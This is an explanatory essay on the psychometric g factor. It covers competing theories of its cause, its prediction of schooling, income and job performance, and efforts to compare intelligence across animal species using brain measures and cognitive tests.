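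The theory fits some other findings. Kovacs and Conway report that very simple mental tasks correlate with IQ at less than 0.30, but correlations reach 0.80 for tasks that require people to remember items while processing something else. In their 2019 paper, they conclude that IQ is an index of specific abilities. On this view g resembles the economic index, but executive processes are a fairly general cause, so the theory is closer to Spearman's theory than Thomson's theory was.

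### Gould, Shalizi and Gardner

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made the best-known attack on g in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981). He accused Spearman and his followers of reification, the mistake of treating an abstraction as a physical thing. He noted that his age, the population of Mexico and the price of Swiss cheese correlated strongly without a common cause, because all three had risen over the same years. He also argued that Thurstone's factors described the same data without g.

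Psychometricians answer that Thurstone's abilities correlate with one another, so g reappears as a factor they share. They can also cite Jensen, who denied that g is a mental process. The first answer is sound. The second defends Jensen but not everyone else, since van der Maas and Dolan's group had the impression that most researchers on individual differences regard g as more than a statistical construct. Bartholomew, who was sympathetic to g, accepted that some other mechanism could have produced the correlations.

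Shalizi goes further and argues that tests correlate because psychologists design them to, and reject new tests that don't agree with the old ones. The blogger Dalliard, in *Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, replies with batteries whose designers had no interest in g. The 1989 Woodcock-Johnson battery was based on the view that g is a statistical artefact, but all the correlations between its 29 subtests were positive. Jean Piaget devised tasks to study how children's thinking develops, not to rank them. When 150 children took 27 such tasks, the tasks produced a general factor and their results correlated highly with Wechsler scores. (The sample included extra children with intellectual disabilities, which inflates correlations.)

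Dalliard's examples refute the claim about test design, but not Shalizi's argument about causes. Dalliard also cites the near-perfect agreement between the g factors of three batteries, and says that a sampling model would predict different factors. It would not if all the batteries draw at random from one pool, because tests in different batteries then correlate by the same rule as tests in the same battery, and each battery's factor reflects the same total.

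The psychologist Howard Gardner proposed in *Frames of Mind* (1983) that people have several separate intelligences, including musical, bodily and interpersonal ones. He relied heavily on evidence from brain damage and from prodigies with a single outstanding gift. Dalliard objects that calling athletic skill an intelligence merely redefines the word. In *Beyond g* (2006), Beth Visser and colleagues tested the theory by giving 200 adults two tests for each of eight proposed intelligences. The linguistic, logical, spatial, naturalistic and interpersonal tests loaded substantially on g, while the musical, bodily and intrapersonal tests generally loaded less. Gardner's intelligences are therefore not independent, although some of the abilities he added are only weakly related to g.

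### Did g rise over the twentieth century?

Average scores on intelligence tests rose in many countries during the twentieth century, a trend named after the political scientist James Flynn. According to figures from Flynn that Kovacs and Conway cite, scores on Raven's matrices rose by as much as 15 IQ points in a generation. Scores on vocabulary and mental arithmetic rose by only 2 or 3 points in half a century.

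If g alone had risen, each test should have gained in proportion to its loading. In the study of 436 adults, vocabulary tests loaded about 0.81 on g and Raven's test 0.67, so a 15-point rise in g should have added about 12 points to vocabulary and 10 to Raven's. But Raven's test gained far more. Pietschnig and Martin Voracek found a smaller contrast in *One Century of Global IQ Gains* (2015), which combined data from 31 countries. Scores rose by 0.41 points a year on fluid tests and 0.21 on crystallized ones, which is still the opposite of the order these loadings predict.

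Some defenders of g conclude that the gains were in narrower abilities and that g itself hardly changed. But Kovacs and Conway review studies in which g and fluid reasoning correlate at 0.93 or higher. Anyone who treats the two as identical must conclude that g rose a great deal, because fluid reasoning scores did. A single number for the difference between generations would therefore depend on which tests were used, even though the same tests rank people within a generation fairly consistently.

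The rival theories explain uneven gains more easily, since schooling or other changes could improve some processes and not others. In the mutualism simulation, when one ability improves because its limit is raised, each of the others improves a sixth as much, so a 15-point gain in reasoning would add 2.5 points to vocabulary. But the researchers did not set the strength of the links to match real people, and uneven gains are weak evidence for a theory that is compatible with almost any pattern of gains.

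### Tests that could separate the explanations

More correlations from a single round of testing won't show whether Spearman's or Thomson's model is right. Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary (2013), in *Measuring mental capacity*, call the two models statistically indistinguishable, although they imply very different things about the brain. Evidence for a single cause would have to come from elsewhere. For example, researchers might find a brain property that accounted for most of g, and show that altering it changed performance on every kind of test.

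Mutualism predicts that strength in one ability speeds growth in others, which researchers can check by testing the same people repeatedly. Rogier Kievit and colleagues did this in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* (2017). They studied 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those who started with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who started with better reasoning gained more in vocabulary. A mutualism model fitted these changes better than either a model in which g drove both abilities or one in which people used reasoning to acquire knowledge.

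Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, found the same pattern in 227 children aged 6 to 8. Their simulations with similar amounts of data showed that the rival models would almost certainly have fit better if they had been true. This is the best evidence for mutualism so far, but it concerns only two abilities, and the study did not randomly assign children to learn more words, so good schools or attentive parents could have contributed to both gains. An experiment that improved one ability and then measured the others would be more convincing. As van der Maas and Kan acknowledge, gains from training one ability often transfer weakly and only to related abilities, but mutualism requires only weak links, which makes it harder to refute.

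Process overlap theory can be tested more directly, because it names the processes that intelligence tests should share. *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* (2021) measured how well people suppressed distractions, switched between tasks and cleared outdated items from working memory. Once these abilities were separated from general speed, their correlations with fluid intelligence were small and inconsistent. Speed itself correlated somewhat more strongly with fluid intelligence, which fits Jensen's proposal better. The weak correlations may be partly due to the tasks, since psychologists designed many of them to compare experimental conditions, and measuring differences between individuals requires much higher reliability.

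## What g predicts about education and income

Employers, schools and armies use intelligence tests to predict how people will do later, and the tests can do this whether g has one cause or many. Defenders of g also cite its predictive power as evidence that it is real. Childhood scores correlate with examination results a few years later and with occupation and pay decades later, though the correlations range from very strong for school examinations to weak for income.

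### Examinations and grades

*Intelligence and educational achievement* (Deary, Strand and colleagues, 2007) followed more than 70,000 English children, who took reasoning tests at age 11 and national examinations in up to 25 subjects at 16. The researchers estimated g from the tests and, in the same way, a general factor of achievement from the examinations. The two correlated at 0.81, so g at 11 accounted for about 66 per cent of the variation in general achievement at 16.

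Two factors correlate more closely than actual scores do, as with the g factors of different test batteries. When pupils' total examination scores replace the achievement factor, their correlation with g is about 0.7. The g factor accounted for 58.6 per cent of the variation in mathematics scores, 48 per cent in English and 18.1 per cent in art and design.

An important threshold at 16 was five or more passes at grades A* to C. Among children with average g at 11, 58 per cent reached it, compared with 91 per cent of those one standard deviation above average and 16 per cent of those one standard deviation below.

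Girls had no advantage in g, but they did better than boys in every subject except physics, and 61 per cent of them reached the threshold, compared with 50 per cent of boys. Something besides g must have helped them, and self-control is one candidate. Duckworth, Quinn and Tsukayama (2012) followed two groups of American middle-school students and argued that standardised test scores depend more on intelligence, while report-card grades depend more on self-control, which helps students study, finish homework and behave well in class.

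Grades are less closely related to intelligence than examination results were in the English study. Across 240 samples with 105,185 pupils, the average correlation between intelligence tests and school grades is 0.44, or 0.54 after correction for measurement error and for samples with a narrow range of ability. *The Relative Importance of Intelligence and Motivation as Predictors of School Achievement* (Kriegbaum, Becker and Spinath, 2018) combined 74 studies that had measured both intelligence and motivation in the same pupils. Together the two traits explained 24 per cent of the variation in achievement. Intelligence alone accounted for about 16 percentage points, motivation alone for 4, and the two jointly for 4.

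### From school to career

*Intelligence and socioeconomic success*, by the sociologist Tarmo Strenze (2015), includes a meta-analysis, first published in 2007, of studies that tested people's intelligence before measuring their success. The table gives its average correlations, and the last three columns are calculated from them.

| Outcome | Samples (people) | Correlation with intelligence | Share of variation | Expected level of someone two standard deviations above average in intelligence | Chance that the more intelligent of two people is ahead |
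|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 59 (84,828) | 0.56 | 31% | 1.12 above average | 69% |
| Occupation | 45 (72,290) | 0.43 | 18% | 0.86 above average | 64% |
| Income | 31 (58,758) | 0.20 | 4% | 0.40 above average | 56% |

The expected levels are in standard deviations and equal twice the correlation, so a correlation of 0.20 gives someone with an IQ of 130 an expected income 0.4 standard deviations above average. The last column assumes that ability and the outcome are both bell-shaped and that we pick the two people at random. For income, guessing that the more intelligent person earns more would be right only 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss.

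If IQ and income correlate at 0.20, income varies almost as much among people with the same IQ as it does in the whole population, with a standard deviation 98 per cent as large. A weak correlation can still matter to an institution that deals with thousands of people, because individual exceptions partly cancel out in an average.

Strenze corrected these correlations for measurement error. Before correction they were 0.48, 0.36 and 0.16, and these lower figures are the right ones to use when predicting from an actual test score. He also separately analyzed studies that tested people before age 19 and measured their success after 29, where the corrected correlations were 0.56, 0.45 and 0.23.

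The correlation between intelligence and income depends strongly on age. It was 0.01 among people aged 20 to 24, when many of the most able are still studying or have only just started work. It rose to 0.20 in the late twenties and 0.31 in the late thirties. Someone who studied only young adults could wrongly conclude that intelligence has nothing to do with pay.

### Why pay is harder to predict

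No other common predictor of income does much better than intelligence. In the meta-analyses that Strenze compares, educational level has the highest correlation with income, at 0.29, followed by intelligence and parents' income, both at 0.20, and conscientiousness at 0.07.

Schooling depends more directly than pay on the abilities that intelligence tests measure. Pupils and test-takers both have to understand written material, reason about problems and remember what they have learned. Many colleges also select students with admission tests that correlate strongly with IQ. Pay depends on many other things, such as occupation, employer, hours worked and local demand for a skill.

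If intelligence affected income only through education, and nothing else influenced both, we could estimate its correlation with income by multiplying its correlation with education by education's correlation with income. That gives 0.56 × 0.29 = 0.16, not far below the observed 0.20. This calculation is rough, but Falch and Sandgren (2008) reached a similar conclusion by following individuals in *The effect of early cognitive ability on earnings over the life-cycle*. They compared ability at age ten with earnings from age 20 to 65, and found that most of the financial return to early ability came through educational choices. Their sample was everyone in the third grade in the Swedish city of Malmö in 1938 (described in the later journal version by Falch and Sandgren Massih).

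How much ability raises pay also varies by country and industry. Strenze presents survey data from 22 countries in which skill with numbers made the most difference to pay in the United States, and among the least in Norway and Sweden. Wages in finance rose greatly over several decades. The economist Michael Böhm looked for a matching rise in the cognitive and other abilities of people who worked in Swedish finance and found none, either on average or at the top, which means the industry was paying similar people more.

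Wealth is even less closely related to test scores. Jay Zagorsky studied 7,403 Americans who had taken a military aptitude test in their youth and were in their forties by 2004. The caption of Macmillan's textbook figure *Smart and rich?* gives a correlation of 0.30 between their scores and income. Ohio State University's *You Don't Have To Be Smart To Be Rich, Study Finds* (2007) reports that each IQ point was associated with $202 to $616 more income a year. The abstract of Zagorsky's *Do You Have to be Smart to be Rich?* (2007) puts the lower figure at $234, with various other factors held constant.

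Zagorsky found no strong relationship between IQ and wealth among people in similar circumstances. If those circumstances include schooling or income, the comparison leaves out any wealth that people gained because their ability got them a better education or job. Financial trouble didn't rise or fall steadily with IQ. The share of people who had used up their credit-card limit was 7.7 per cent at IQs of 75 and below, 12.1 per cent at 90 and 5.4 per cent at 115, and then rose again. He suggested that people with high scores save less, but his data couldn't show this.

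### The highest earners

A correlation describes the whole range with one straight line, which could hide a change near the top. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the pay of 59,000 Swedish men between the ages of 35 and 45 with their scores on an ability test taken for military service at 18 or 19. Average ability rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them.

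According to Fortune (2023), the researchers concluded that family resources or luck probably explained extreme success better than ability did. They didn't test this directly, because the plateau shows only that measured cognitive ability no longer separated the groups. The study also covered only men in one country and left out other kinds of ability (University of Amsterdam, 2023).

The economist Marko Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, repeated the analysis with Finnish military tests and found no plateau. Men in the top 1 per cent of earnings had an average test score at the 80th percentile, 12 percentile points above the average for men at the 90th percentile of earnings. From the 80th to the 90th percentile of earnings, the average score rose by only 8 percentile points. The Swedish researchers had used a nine-level scale whose top level includes everyone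 more than about 1.75 standard deviations above average. Terviö found the same curve shape with this scale and a much finer one, so the coarse scale is unlikely to explain the Swedish result. He called the difference between the countries a mystery.

Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö (2024), in *Steeper at the Top*, studied more than 350,000 men each from Finland and Norway. The economics blog Marginal Revolution quotes their summary in *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024). The two countries gave very similar results, with ability rising most steeply among the highest earners. Almost none of these earners had the lowest scores, though some men with high scores earned very little. High ability therefore looks more like a common requirement for very high pay than a guarantee of it. Since the results from two countries contradict it, the plateau found in Sweden can't safely be treated as a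 general rule.

The Swedish study grouped men by pay and compared their ability, but judging whether more ability helps requires knowing how pay changes with ability. The two analyses can give different answers because very high pay may also go to many people of moderate ability who had family connections or good luck. Terviö analysed the Finnish data both ways and found that men with higher scores earned more on average at every level, including the highest.

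On ordinary tests, the scores of exceptionally able people bunch near the top mark. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley began in the United States in the 1970s, avoided this problem by giving 12- and 13-year-olds a college admission test designed for students several years older. It then followed the children into adulthood. Even within the top 1 per cent, those with higher scores went on to earn more doctorates and patents on average. Terviö cites a study of Finnish data that shows a similar trend over a wider range of scores. About 7 per cent of men with the highest score on a test of abstract figures had become inventors, compared with less than 1 per cent of men who scored below the median.

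So there is no good evidence that further ability becomes useless above some threshold. But these results are all averages, and most of the Finnish men with the highest score never became inventors.

### Performance at work

Intelligence also predicts job performance, which is different from pay. The standard estimates come from meta-analyses by John Hunter, Frank Schmidt and others. Strenze cites a correlation of 0.53 between intelligence and supervisors' ratings, based on 425 studies, and a later estimate of 0.51. Deary (2005), in *Intelligence, health and death*, called intelligence tests unrivalled as predictors of job performance, but warned that this doesn't mean they account for most of the differences between people. With a correlation of 0.51, they account for 26 per cent of the differences in performance ratings.

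Much of that figure comes from statistical corrections. A firm can rate only the people it hires. If it hires the more able applicants, its employees differ less in ability than the applicants did, and this lowers the correlation among employees. Psychologists call the problem range restriction. To estimate the correlation among applicants, they use a formula such as this:

corrected correlation = ur / √(1 + (u² − 1)r²)

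Here r is the correlation among employees, and u is the standard deviation of ability among applicants divided by that among employees. Suppose r is 0.25. If applicants vary 1.5 times as much as employees, the corrected correlation is 0.36. If they vary only 1.1 times as much, it is 0.27. From the same data, ability would therefore account for 13 per cent of the variation in performance in the first case and 7 per cent in the second.

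In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier researchers had overcorrected for range restriction, and they revised the estimate for intelligence substantially downwards. Many of the original studies tested employees who had been hired without the test. In such groups u may be close to 1, but the earlier researchers applied a correction derived from other studies. Defenders of the higher estimates reply that employers also select for ability in other ways, such as by educational qualifications, so ignoring range restriction in these studies makes the estimates too low.

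The dispute is hard to settle because few old studies recorded how much the applicants varied. Corrections can also raise the estimate. RIOT IQ's *Exploring the Link Between IQ and Success* (2026), from the test company that employs Warne, cites a 2008 analysis that raised the correlations to between 0.50 and 0.68, with the highest for the most complex jobs. For an employer choosing among real applicants, each of these figures is an estimate that depends on how much the applicants vary.

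### Family, siblings and schooling

Intelligence could predict success without causing it. Strenze describes three explanations for the relationship. More intelligent people may do better because they solve problems better. Wealthy and educated parents may give children advantages that raise both their test scores and their later status. Or the tests may create the relationship, because colleges and employers use them to decide whom to admit or hire.

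Family background can't fully explain why intelligence predicts success. An index of parents' education, occupation and income correlated with a person's education at 0.55, occupation at 0.38 and income at 0.18, each slightly lower than the correlation for intelligence. If intelligence scores merely reflected family background, background should have been the clearly better predictor. Many studies have also found that intelligence and parents' status each still predict success when the other is held constant.

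Intelligence and parents' status predict income almost equally well. Strenze compared them within 12 samples and found a statistically significant difference in only five. Intelligence was the better predictor in two of these and parents' status in three. For occupation, seven differences were significant, and intelligence was the better predictor in all seven.

Researchers can control for family background more thoroughly by comparing siblings, who share parents, a home and usually a neighbourhood. These comparisons have generally found that the sibling with the higher score does better, which suggests that intelligence has an effect of its own. But siblings also differ in health, personality and many of their genes, any of which could affect both scores and careers, so the comparisons are not equivalent to an experiment.

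The evidence on the third explanation is thin. One study that Strenze reviews found that IQ and income were more strongly correlated in American states where employers tested more of their staff. He found the same tendency among individuals, but it was too weak to rule out chance. College admission is a clearer case, because a test that decides who gets in will necessarily be related to who gets a degree.

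Schooling also affects intelligence. In 2018, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined studies of this effect and found that additional education raised IQ. Some of the studies used changes in the law that kept pupils in school longer, and others compared children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school. Neither the law nor the date depends on a child's ability, so the extra schooling is the likely cause of any difference in scores. As with the IQ gains over the twentieth century, a higher total score doesn't show whether g rose or only some of the abilities that contribute to the score.

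This makes the correlation of 0.56 between intelligence and education harder to interpret. In Strenze's data, the correlation was 0.42 for children tested between ages 3 and 10, and 0.58 for those tested between 16 and 18. Older children's scores are more stable, which would raise the correlation, but by 16 some pupils have also had better schooling than others. The figure for young children is therefore a better guide to how well ability predicts education before school has had much influence, although it may be too low because young children are hard to test reliably.

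### What specific abilities add

For broad outcomes, people with the same g have roughly the same prospects whatever their particular strengths, and g is usually a much better predictor than specific abilities are. Specific abilities matter more when the outcome is specific. Among English 11-year-olds, for example, verbal ability beyond what g would predict explained up to 29 per cent of girls' lead in English, and boys' stronger quantitative skills explained half of their lead in mathematics.

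Occupations also differ in abilities other than g. Engineers and mechanics tend to have high technical ability, while lawyers and religious workers tend to have less. Among men, occupation is related to technical ability about 80 per cent as strongly as it is to g. The precocious youth study found a similar pattern among very able people. Children whose mathematical scores were well above their verbal scores more often made their careers in science and technology, and those whose verbal scores were well above their mathematical scores more often in the humanities, a difference that their total scores would not have predicted.

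Abilities that intelligence tests don't measure may be as important for earnings as those they do. The Finnish military also gave recruits a questionnaire on traits such as self-confidence and motivation to lead. Scores on it had a correlation of only 0.41 with cognitive scores, but Terviö found that both scores were related to earnings in much the same way, including the steeper rise at the top.

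### Prediction without a single cause or a unit

A measure can predict well without being a single quantity. Strenze's index of parental status predicts education almost as well as intelligence does (0.55 against 0.56), but it is a composite of schooling, jobs and money, and no one supposes that a single thing in the parents produces all three. Thomson's independent elements, or the linked abilities of mutualism, could likewise produce a total score that predicts as well as one produced by a single cause.

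Terviö's measure of cognitive ability combined scores on verbal, arithmetic and visuospatial tests, weighted to predict earnings as well as possible. Weighting the scores to predict examination results or inventions instead would have changed how some men ranked.

Earnings don't give intelligence a fixed unit, even though a euro is the same size at every level. If we defined equal steps in ability as those that add equal amounts to average pay, a step would change size when a person moved from Sweden to the United States, or when wages in finance rose. The steps would also depend on how we expressed earnings. When Terviö plotted men's earnings rank against their test rank, the line was almost straight from the 15th to the 90th percentile and only a little steeper above that. When he used euros instead of earnings rank, the rise at the top was more pronounced.

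The relationship between ability and pay also depends on the scale used for ability. On a bell curve, the step from the 98th to the 99th percentile is about eleven times as wide as the step from the 50th to the 51st. If pay rises faster per percentile near the top, employers may be paying more for each unit of ability, or each percentile there may cover more units. We can't tell which from earnings data, because the bell curve is itself an assumption.

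## Comparing animal species by brain measures and test batteries

An IQ score ranks a person against other people, so it can't be used to rank a chimpanzee or a crow. Biologists who want to rank species by intelligence need a measure that works for all of them. They have tried physical properties of the brain and performance on the same problems given to many species. Naturalists ranked animals long before they had either kind of data.

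### The ladder of nature

Aristotle ranked living things from plants up through simple animals to humans. Later writers called this ranking the *scala naturae*, or ladder of nature, and some psychologists still used a version of it well into the twentieth century. In the 1960s, M. E. Bitterman gave several species problems in which the rewarded choice kept reversing or choices were rewarded only some of the time. Fish and rats responded differently. Turtles behaved like fish on visual problems but not on spatial ones, and pigeons behaved like fish only when the reward was uncertain. Bitterman described this pattern as an ascent of the scale.

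William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell objected in 1969 that there is no such scale. Living species are the tips of a branching tree, and none of Bitterman's animals descends from another. Chimpanzees aren't our ancestors either, since they and humans share an ancestor that lived millions of years ago and both lines have evolved since. Dewey (2007), in an online psychology textbook, concludes from this that a slightly cleverer rat would not think like a cat.

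Gary Greenberg, a comparative psychologist at Wichita State University, replied that evolution does tend towards greater complexity. He defended a modified ladder made up of levels of organisation.

We can still rank species that sit on different branches of the evolutionary tree. For example, we can rank mammals by weight, although no living mammal species is the ancestor of another. But Hodos and Campbell's objection removes the main reason to expect the same order for every ability, so a ranking has to be justified by measurement.

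### Brain mass, EQ and neuron counts

Brain mass is the simplest measure, but larger animals need more brain to control their muscles and process their senses. Dividing brain mass by body mass overcorrects for this. According to Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that reviewed brain measures for a project on animal sentience, the brain makes up about 2 per cent of a human's body mass and nearly 10 per cent of a shrew's.

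In the late 1960s and early 1970s, Harry Jerison developed the encephalization quotient, or EQ, which compares an animal's brain with the brain expected for its body size. With both masses in grams, his formula for mammals is:

EQ = brain mass / (0.12 × body mass^(2/3))

The exponent means that a mammal eight times as heavy as another should have a brain four times as heavy. A 45-kilogram chimpanzee should have a brain of about 152 grams. If its brain actually weighs 380 grams, its EQ is 2.5. As *Assessing Relevance of External Cognitive Measures* explains, the idea is that brain tissue beyond what the body requires is available for cognition.

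The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel compares brains by counting their neurons. She dissolves brain tissue into a suspension of cell nuclei, then counts the nuclei in small samples. Her method showed that neurons are packed much more densely in some brains than in others. A grey parrot, for example, has about as many neurons as an owl monkey, whose brain is twice as heavy.

| Animal | Brain mass | EQ | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cortex (pallium in birds) |
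|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 0.4 g | 0.5 | 71 million | 14 million |
| Grey parrot | 9 g | about 1 | 1.6 billion | 0.9 billion |
| Raven (a large crow) | 14 g | about 1 | 2.2 billion | 1.2 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 380 g | 2.5 | 28 billion | 6 billion |
| Human | 1,350 g | 7.5 | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| African elephant | 4,200 g | about 1 | 257 billion | 6 billion |
| Sperm whale | up to 9,000 g | about 0.6 | no full count | disputed |

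The EQs for the birds, elephant and whale are rough values calculated by applying Jerison's mammal formula to typical body masses. The chimpanzee's neuron counts are estimates.

The whale ranks first by brain mass and humans third, but humans rank first by encephalization quotient (EQ), with the whale just above the mouse. An elephant has three times as many neurons as a human, although nearly all of them are in its cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement. Humans have more neurons in the cortex than elephants do, but perhaps not more than whales. One team counted about 37 billion neurons in the cortex of a pilot whale, while Herculano-Houzel has argued that whales should have fewer than humans.

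All four measures rank humans above chimpanzees and chimpanzees above mice. They also rank chimpanzees above the crow and the parrot, though by very different margins. The chimpanzee's brain is 27 times as heavy as the raven's but has only about five times as many neurons in the cortex. The order of humans, elephants and whales depends on the measure.

Choosing EQ because it ranks humans first assumes part of what the measure should show. EQ does less well among other animals. It ranks capuchin monkeys above chimpanzees and gorillas, although the apes do better in cognitive tests. An animal's EQ also depends on which species are used to calculate its expected brain size. According to *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition*, the human brain is seven times the size expected from other mammals, but only three times the size expected from other primates.

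### Which gap is larger

The commonly cited EQs are 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. Subtracting these values gives a gap of 2 between mouse and chimpanzee and a larger gap of 5 between chimpanzee and human. The lower gap is larger if the values are compared as ratios, because a chimpanzee has five times the EQ of a mouse and a human has three times that of a chimpanzee.

On the other measures too, the gap between human and chimpanzee is larger than the gap between chimpanzee and mouse in absolute terms, but smaller as a ratio. A human brain is 970 grams heavier than a chimpanzee's, which is only 380 grams heavier than a mouse's. But the chimpanzee's brain is about 950 times as heavy as the mouse's, while the human brain is less than four times as heavy as the chimpanzee's.

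Both answers are true of brains, because EQ and brain mass are ratio scales. But we can't apply either to intelligence without knowing how intelligence grows with EQ. The step from chimpanzee to human is larger if each extra unit of EQ adds the same amount of intelligence, while the step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger if each doubling of EQ adds the same amount.

### Which brain measure predicts performance

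One way to choose between brain measures is to see which best predicts how species perform. Deaner (2006), in *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others?*, used published experiments to look for general differences in ability among primates. According to the summary in *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017), the analysis covered 24 groups of primates and nine kinds of problem, such as reaching around a barrier or following a hidden object. A single variable correctly predicted 85 per cent of the species rankings, and great apes ranked highest.

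In 2007, Deaner, Judith Burkart, Carel van Schaik and Karin Isler compared these ability estimates with several brain measures, including EQ. Overall brain size predicted ability best. Deaner told Grand Valley State University, his employer, that completely controlling for body size was "almost certainly a mistake". He still thought some correction was probably needed, since elephants and whales have larger brains than people do. Men's brains are also larger than women's on average, without any consistent difference in IQ. The team had data on too few species to determine how large the correction should be.

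How much we correct for body size can reverse a ranking. *A farewell to EQ* proposes an exponent of about 0.27 in place of Jerison's two thirds, based on how brain size varies with body size between males and females of the same species. A gorilla's brain is roughly seven times as heavy as a capuchin's, and its body is roughly 40 times as heavy. With an exponent of two thirds, we expect the gorilla's brain to be 11.7 times as heavy, so the capuchin ranks higher. With 0.27, we expect it to be only 2.7 times as heavy, so the gorilla ranks well above the capuchin.

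Such choices matter because body size accounts for more than 90 per cent of the variation in brain size among primates, as *Whatever you want* points out, so a small change in how researchers correct for body size can alter much of the remaining variation. Deaner, Nunn and van Schaik (2000), in *Comparative Tests of Primate Cognition*, had already found that different corrections led to different conclusions about why primate intelligence evolved.

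Evan MacLean and colleagues went beyond primates in 2014, testing 567 animals of 36 species on two tasks of self-control. In one, an animal learned to take food from the open end of an opaque cylinder. The researchers then replaced the cylinder with a transparent one, and the animal had to go round to the opening instead of reaching directly for the visible food. In the other task, the animal repeatedly found food in one place, then watched a person move it elsewhere, and had to search in the new place. Absolute brain volume was the best predictor of success. Burkart and colleagues compared the results with Deaner's ability estimates for the 11 species in both data sets, and found that one set of scores accounted for about 66 per cent of the variation in the other.

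Small birds are a problem for this result. In *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird*, Isaksson, Urhan and Brodin (2018) gave the cylinder task to great tits, which passed 80 per cent of the time. That is nearly as often as crows and apes, although a great tit's brain has 0.1 per cent of the volume of a chimpanzee's. Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws match great apes on this kind of task, according to *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*.

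The birds' scores show that brain volume doesn't set a common limit for birds and mammals on this task, but they don't show that a great tit is as intelligent as an ape. The cylinder task only requires an animal to hold back a movement, which is much less demanding than giving up a small reward now for a larger one later. *The comparative science of "self-control"* argues for similar reasons that we can learn little from MacLean's results about how self-control evolved.

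### Apes, children and Ayumu

In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The physical tasks tested understanding of space, quantity and cause. The social tasks tested learning from others, communication and understanding of other people's intentions.

The children and the chimpanzees were right in about 68 per cent of the physical trials, and the orangutans in about 59 per cent. In the social trials, the children were right 74 per cent of the time, about twice as often as either ape species. Their lead was largest in social learning, where the participants had to copy a person's solution to a problem.

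The children's overall lead therefore depends on how many social tasks the battery includes. On physical tasks alone, they would have been level with chimpanzees. The social tasks may also have favoured the children, because they were watching a member of their own species and the apes were not. The comparison also provides little evidence about adults, because human abilities continue to develop long after the age of two.

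On one task, a chimpanzee seemed to outperform adult humans. In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa of Kyoto University described a young chimpanzee named Ayumu who had learned the numerals from 1 to 9. Five numerals appeared on a touchscreen before white squares covered them, and he had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they hid. When the numerals were visible for 0.65 seconds, Ayumu and a group of university students were both right about 80 per cent of the time. At 0.21 seconds, Ayumu did about as well, but the students fell to about 40 per cent.

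Ayumu had practised far more than the students. Alan Silberberg and David Kearns trained two people on the task in 2009, and both reached his level. Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson found in 2010 that people could match him with practice. Ayumu's scores are therefore poor evidence that chimpanzees have better memories than humans, though a chimpanzee that matches trained adults on any memory task is still remarkable.

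### Macphail's hypothesis

Practice is one of many things besides intelligence that can affect a comparison. The British psychologist Euan Macphail argued in *Brain and Intelligence in Vertebrates* (1982) that nobody had shown any difference in intelligence among non-human vertebrates. A fish may fail a task that a monkey passes because it sees the objects poorly, can't make the required movement or doesn't want the reward. Macphail called such influences contextual variables. He thought humans were more intelligent than other vertebrates because they have language.

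Burkart and colleagues give two examples of how such variables can mislead. Among marmosets and their relatives, females had outperformed males at solving problems, but the males were often watching their surroundings instead of the test. When researchers accounted for attention, the difference disappeared. Memory tests with two hiding places can also underestimate monkeys, because an animal that guesses still gets food half the time and has little reason to remember.

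Critics object that Macphail's hypothesis is almost impossible to refute, because one can always suggest another contextual variable. Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing tasks with a built-in check. In reversal learning, an animal first learns which of two objects hides food, and then the experimenter moves the food to the other object. An animal that couldn't see the objects or didn't want the food would fail the first stage. Reversal learning was also the task most closely related to general ability in Deaner's analysis of primates. Poor eyesight or lack of interest probably wouldn't produce similar rankings on nine kinds of problem, so Macphail's claim looks unlikely for primates. It is harder to rule out when comparing fish with monkeys, because their senses and movements differ much more.

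Other critics think that species differ in specialised abilities. For example, birds that hide food for the winter can have excellent spatial memory without being better at anything else. If these critics are right, Macphail was wrong to say that the species don't differ, but the differences don't form a single scale.

### A general factor within species

Researchers have also looked for a general factor like Spearman's among individuals of one species. The evidence is strongest for mice. Burkart and colleagues review studies in which mice learned mazes, smells and ways to avoid unpleasant events. In most of these studies, one factor accounted for 30 to 40 per cent of the variation in scores. A study of 43 mice compared this factor with 21 other measurements and found that differences in fear, fitness and sensory ability did not explain it.

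The evidence for primates is more mixed. One factor accounted for 48 per cent of the variation in 30 rhesus macaques' performance on six tasks. William Hopkins and colleagues found a general factor in 99 chimpanzees that took 13 tasks from a version of Herrmann's battery, and estimated that genetic differences explained about half the variation in that factor. But Herrmann's group had found two factors in the 106 chimpanzees it tested. The two groups used different statistical methods, and Herrmann's group had assigned the tasks to domains in advance.

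Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, argued that researchers had relied too much on such methods. They combined 555 correlations between pairs of tasks and found an average of 0.185, which they considered weak support for general intelligence in animals.

This low average is compatible with the larger percentages for mice. With six tasks that don't correlate at all, the main component accounts for at least a sixth of the variation, or 17 per cent. If every pair correlates at 0.185, its share is (1 + 5 × 0.185) ÷ 6, or 32 per cent. A share of 30 to 40 per cent from a handful of tasks is therefore weaker evidence of a general factor than it sounds. But animal tests are often unreliable, so the true correlation between abilities may be higher than 0.185.

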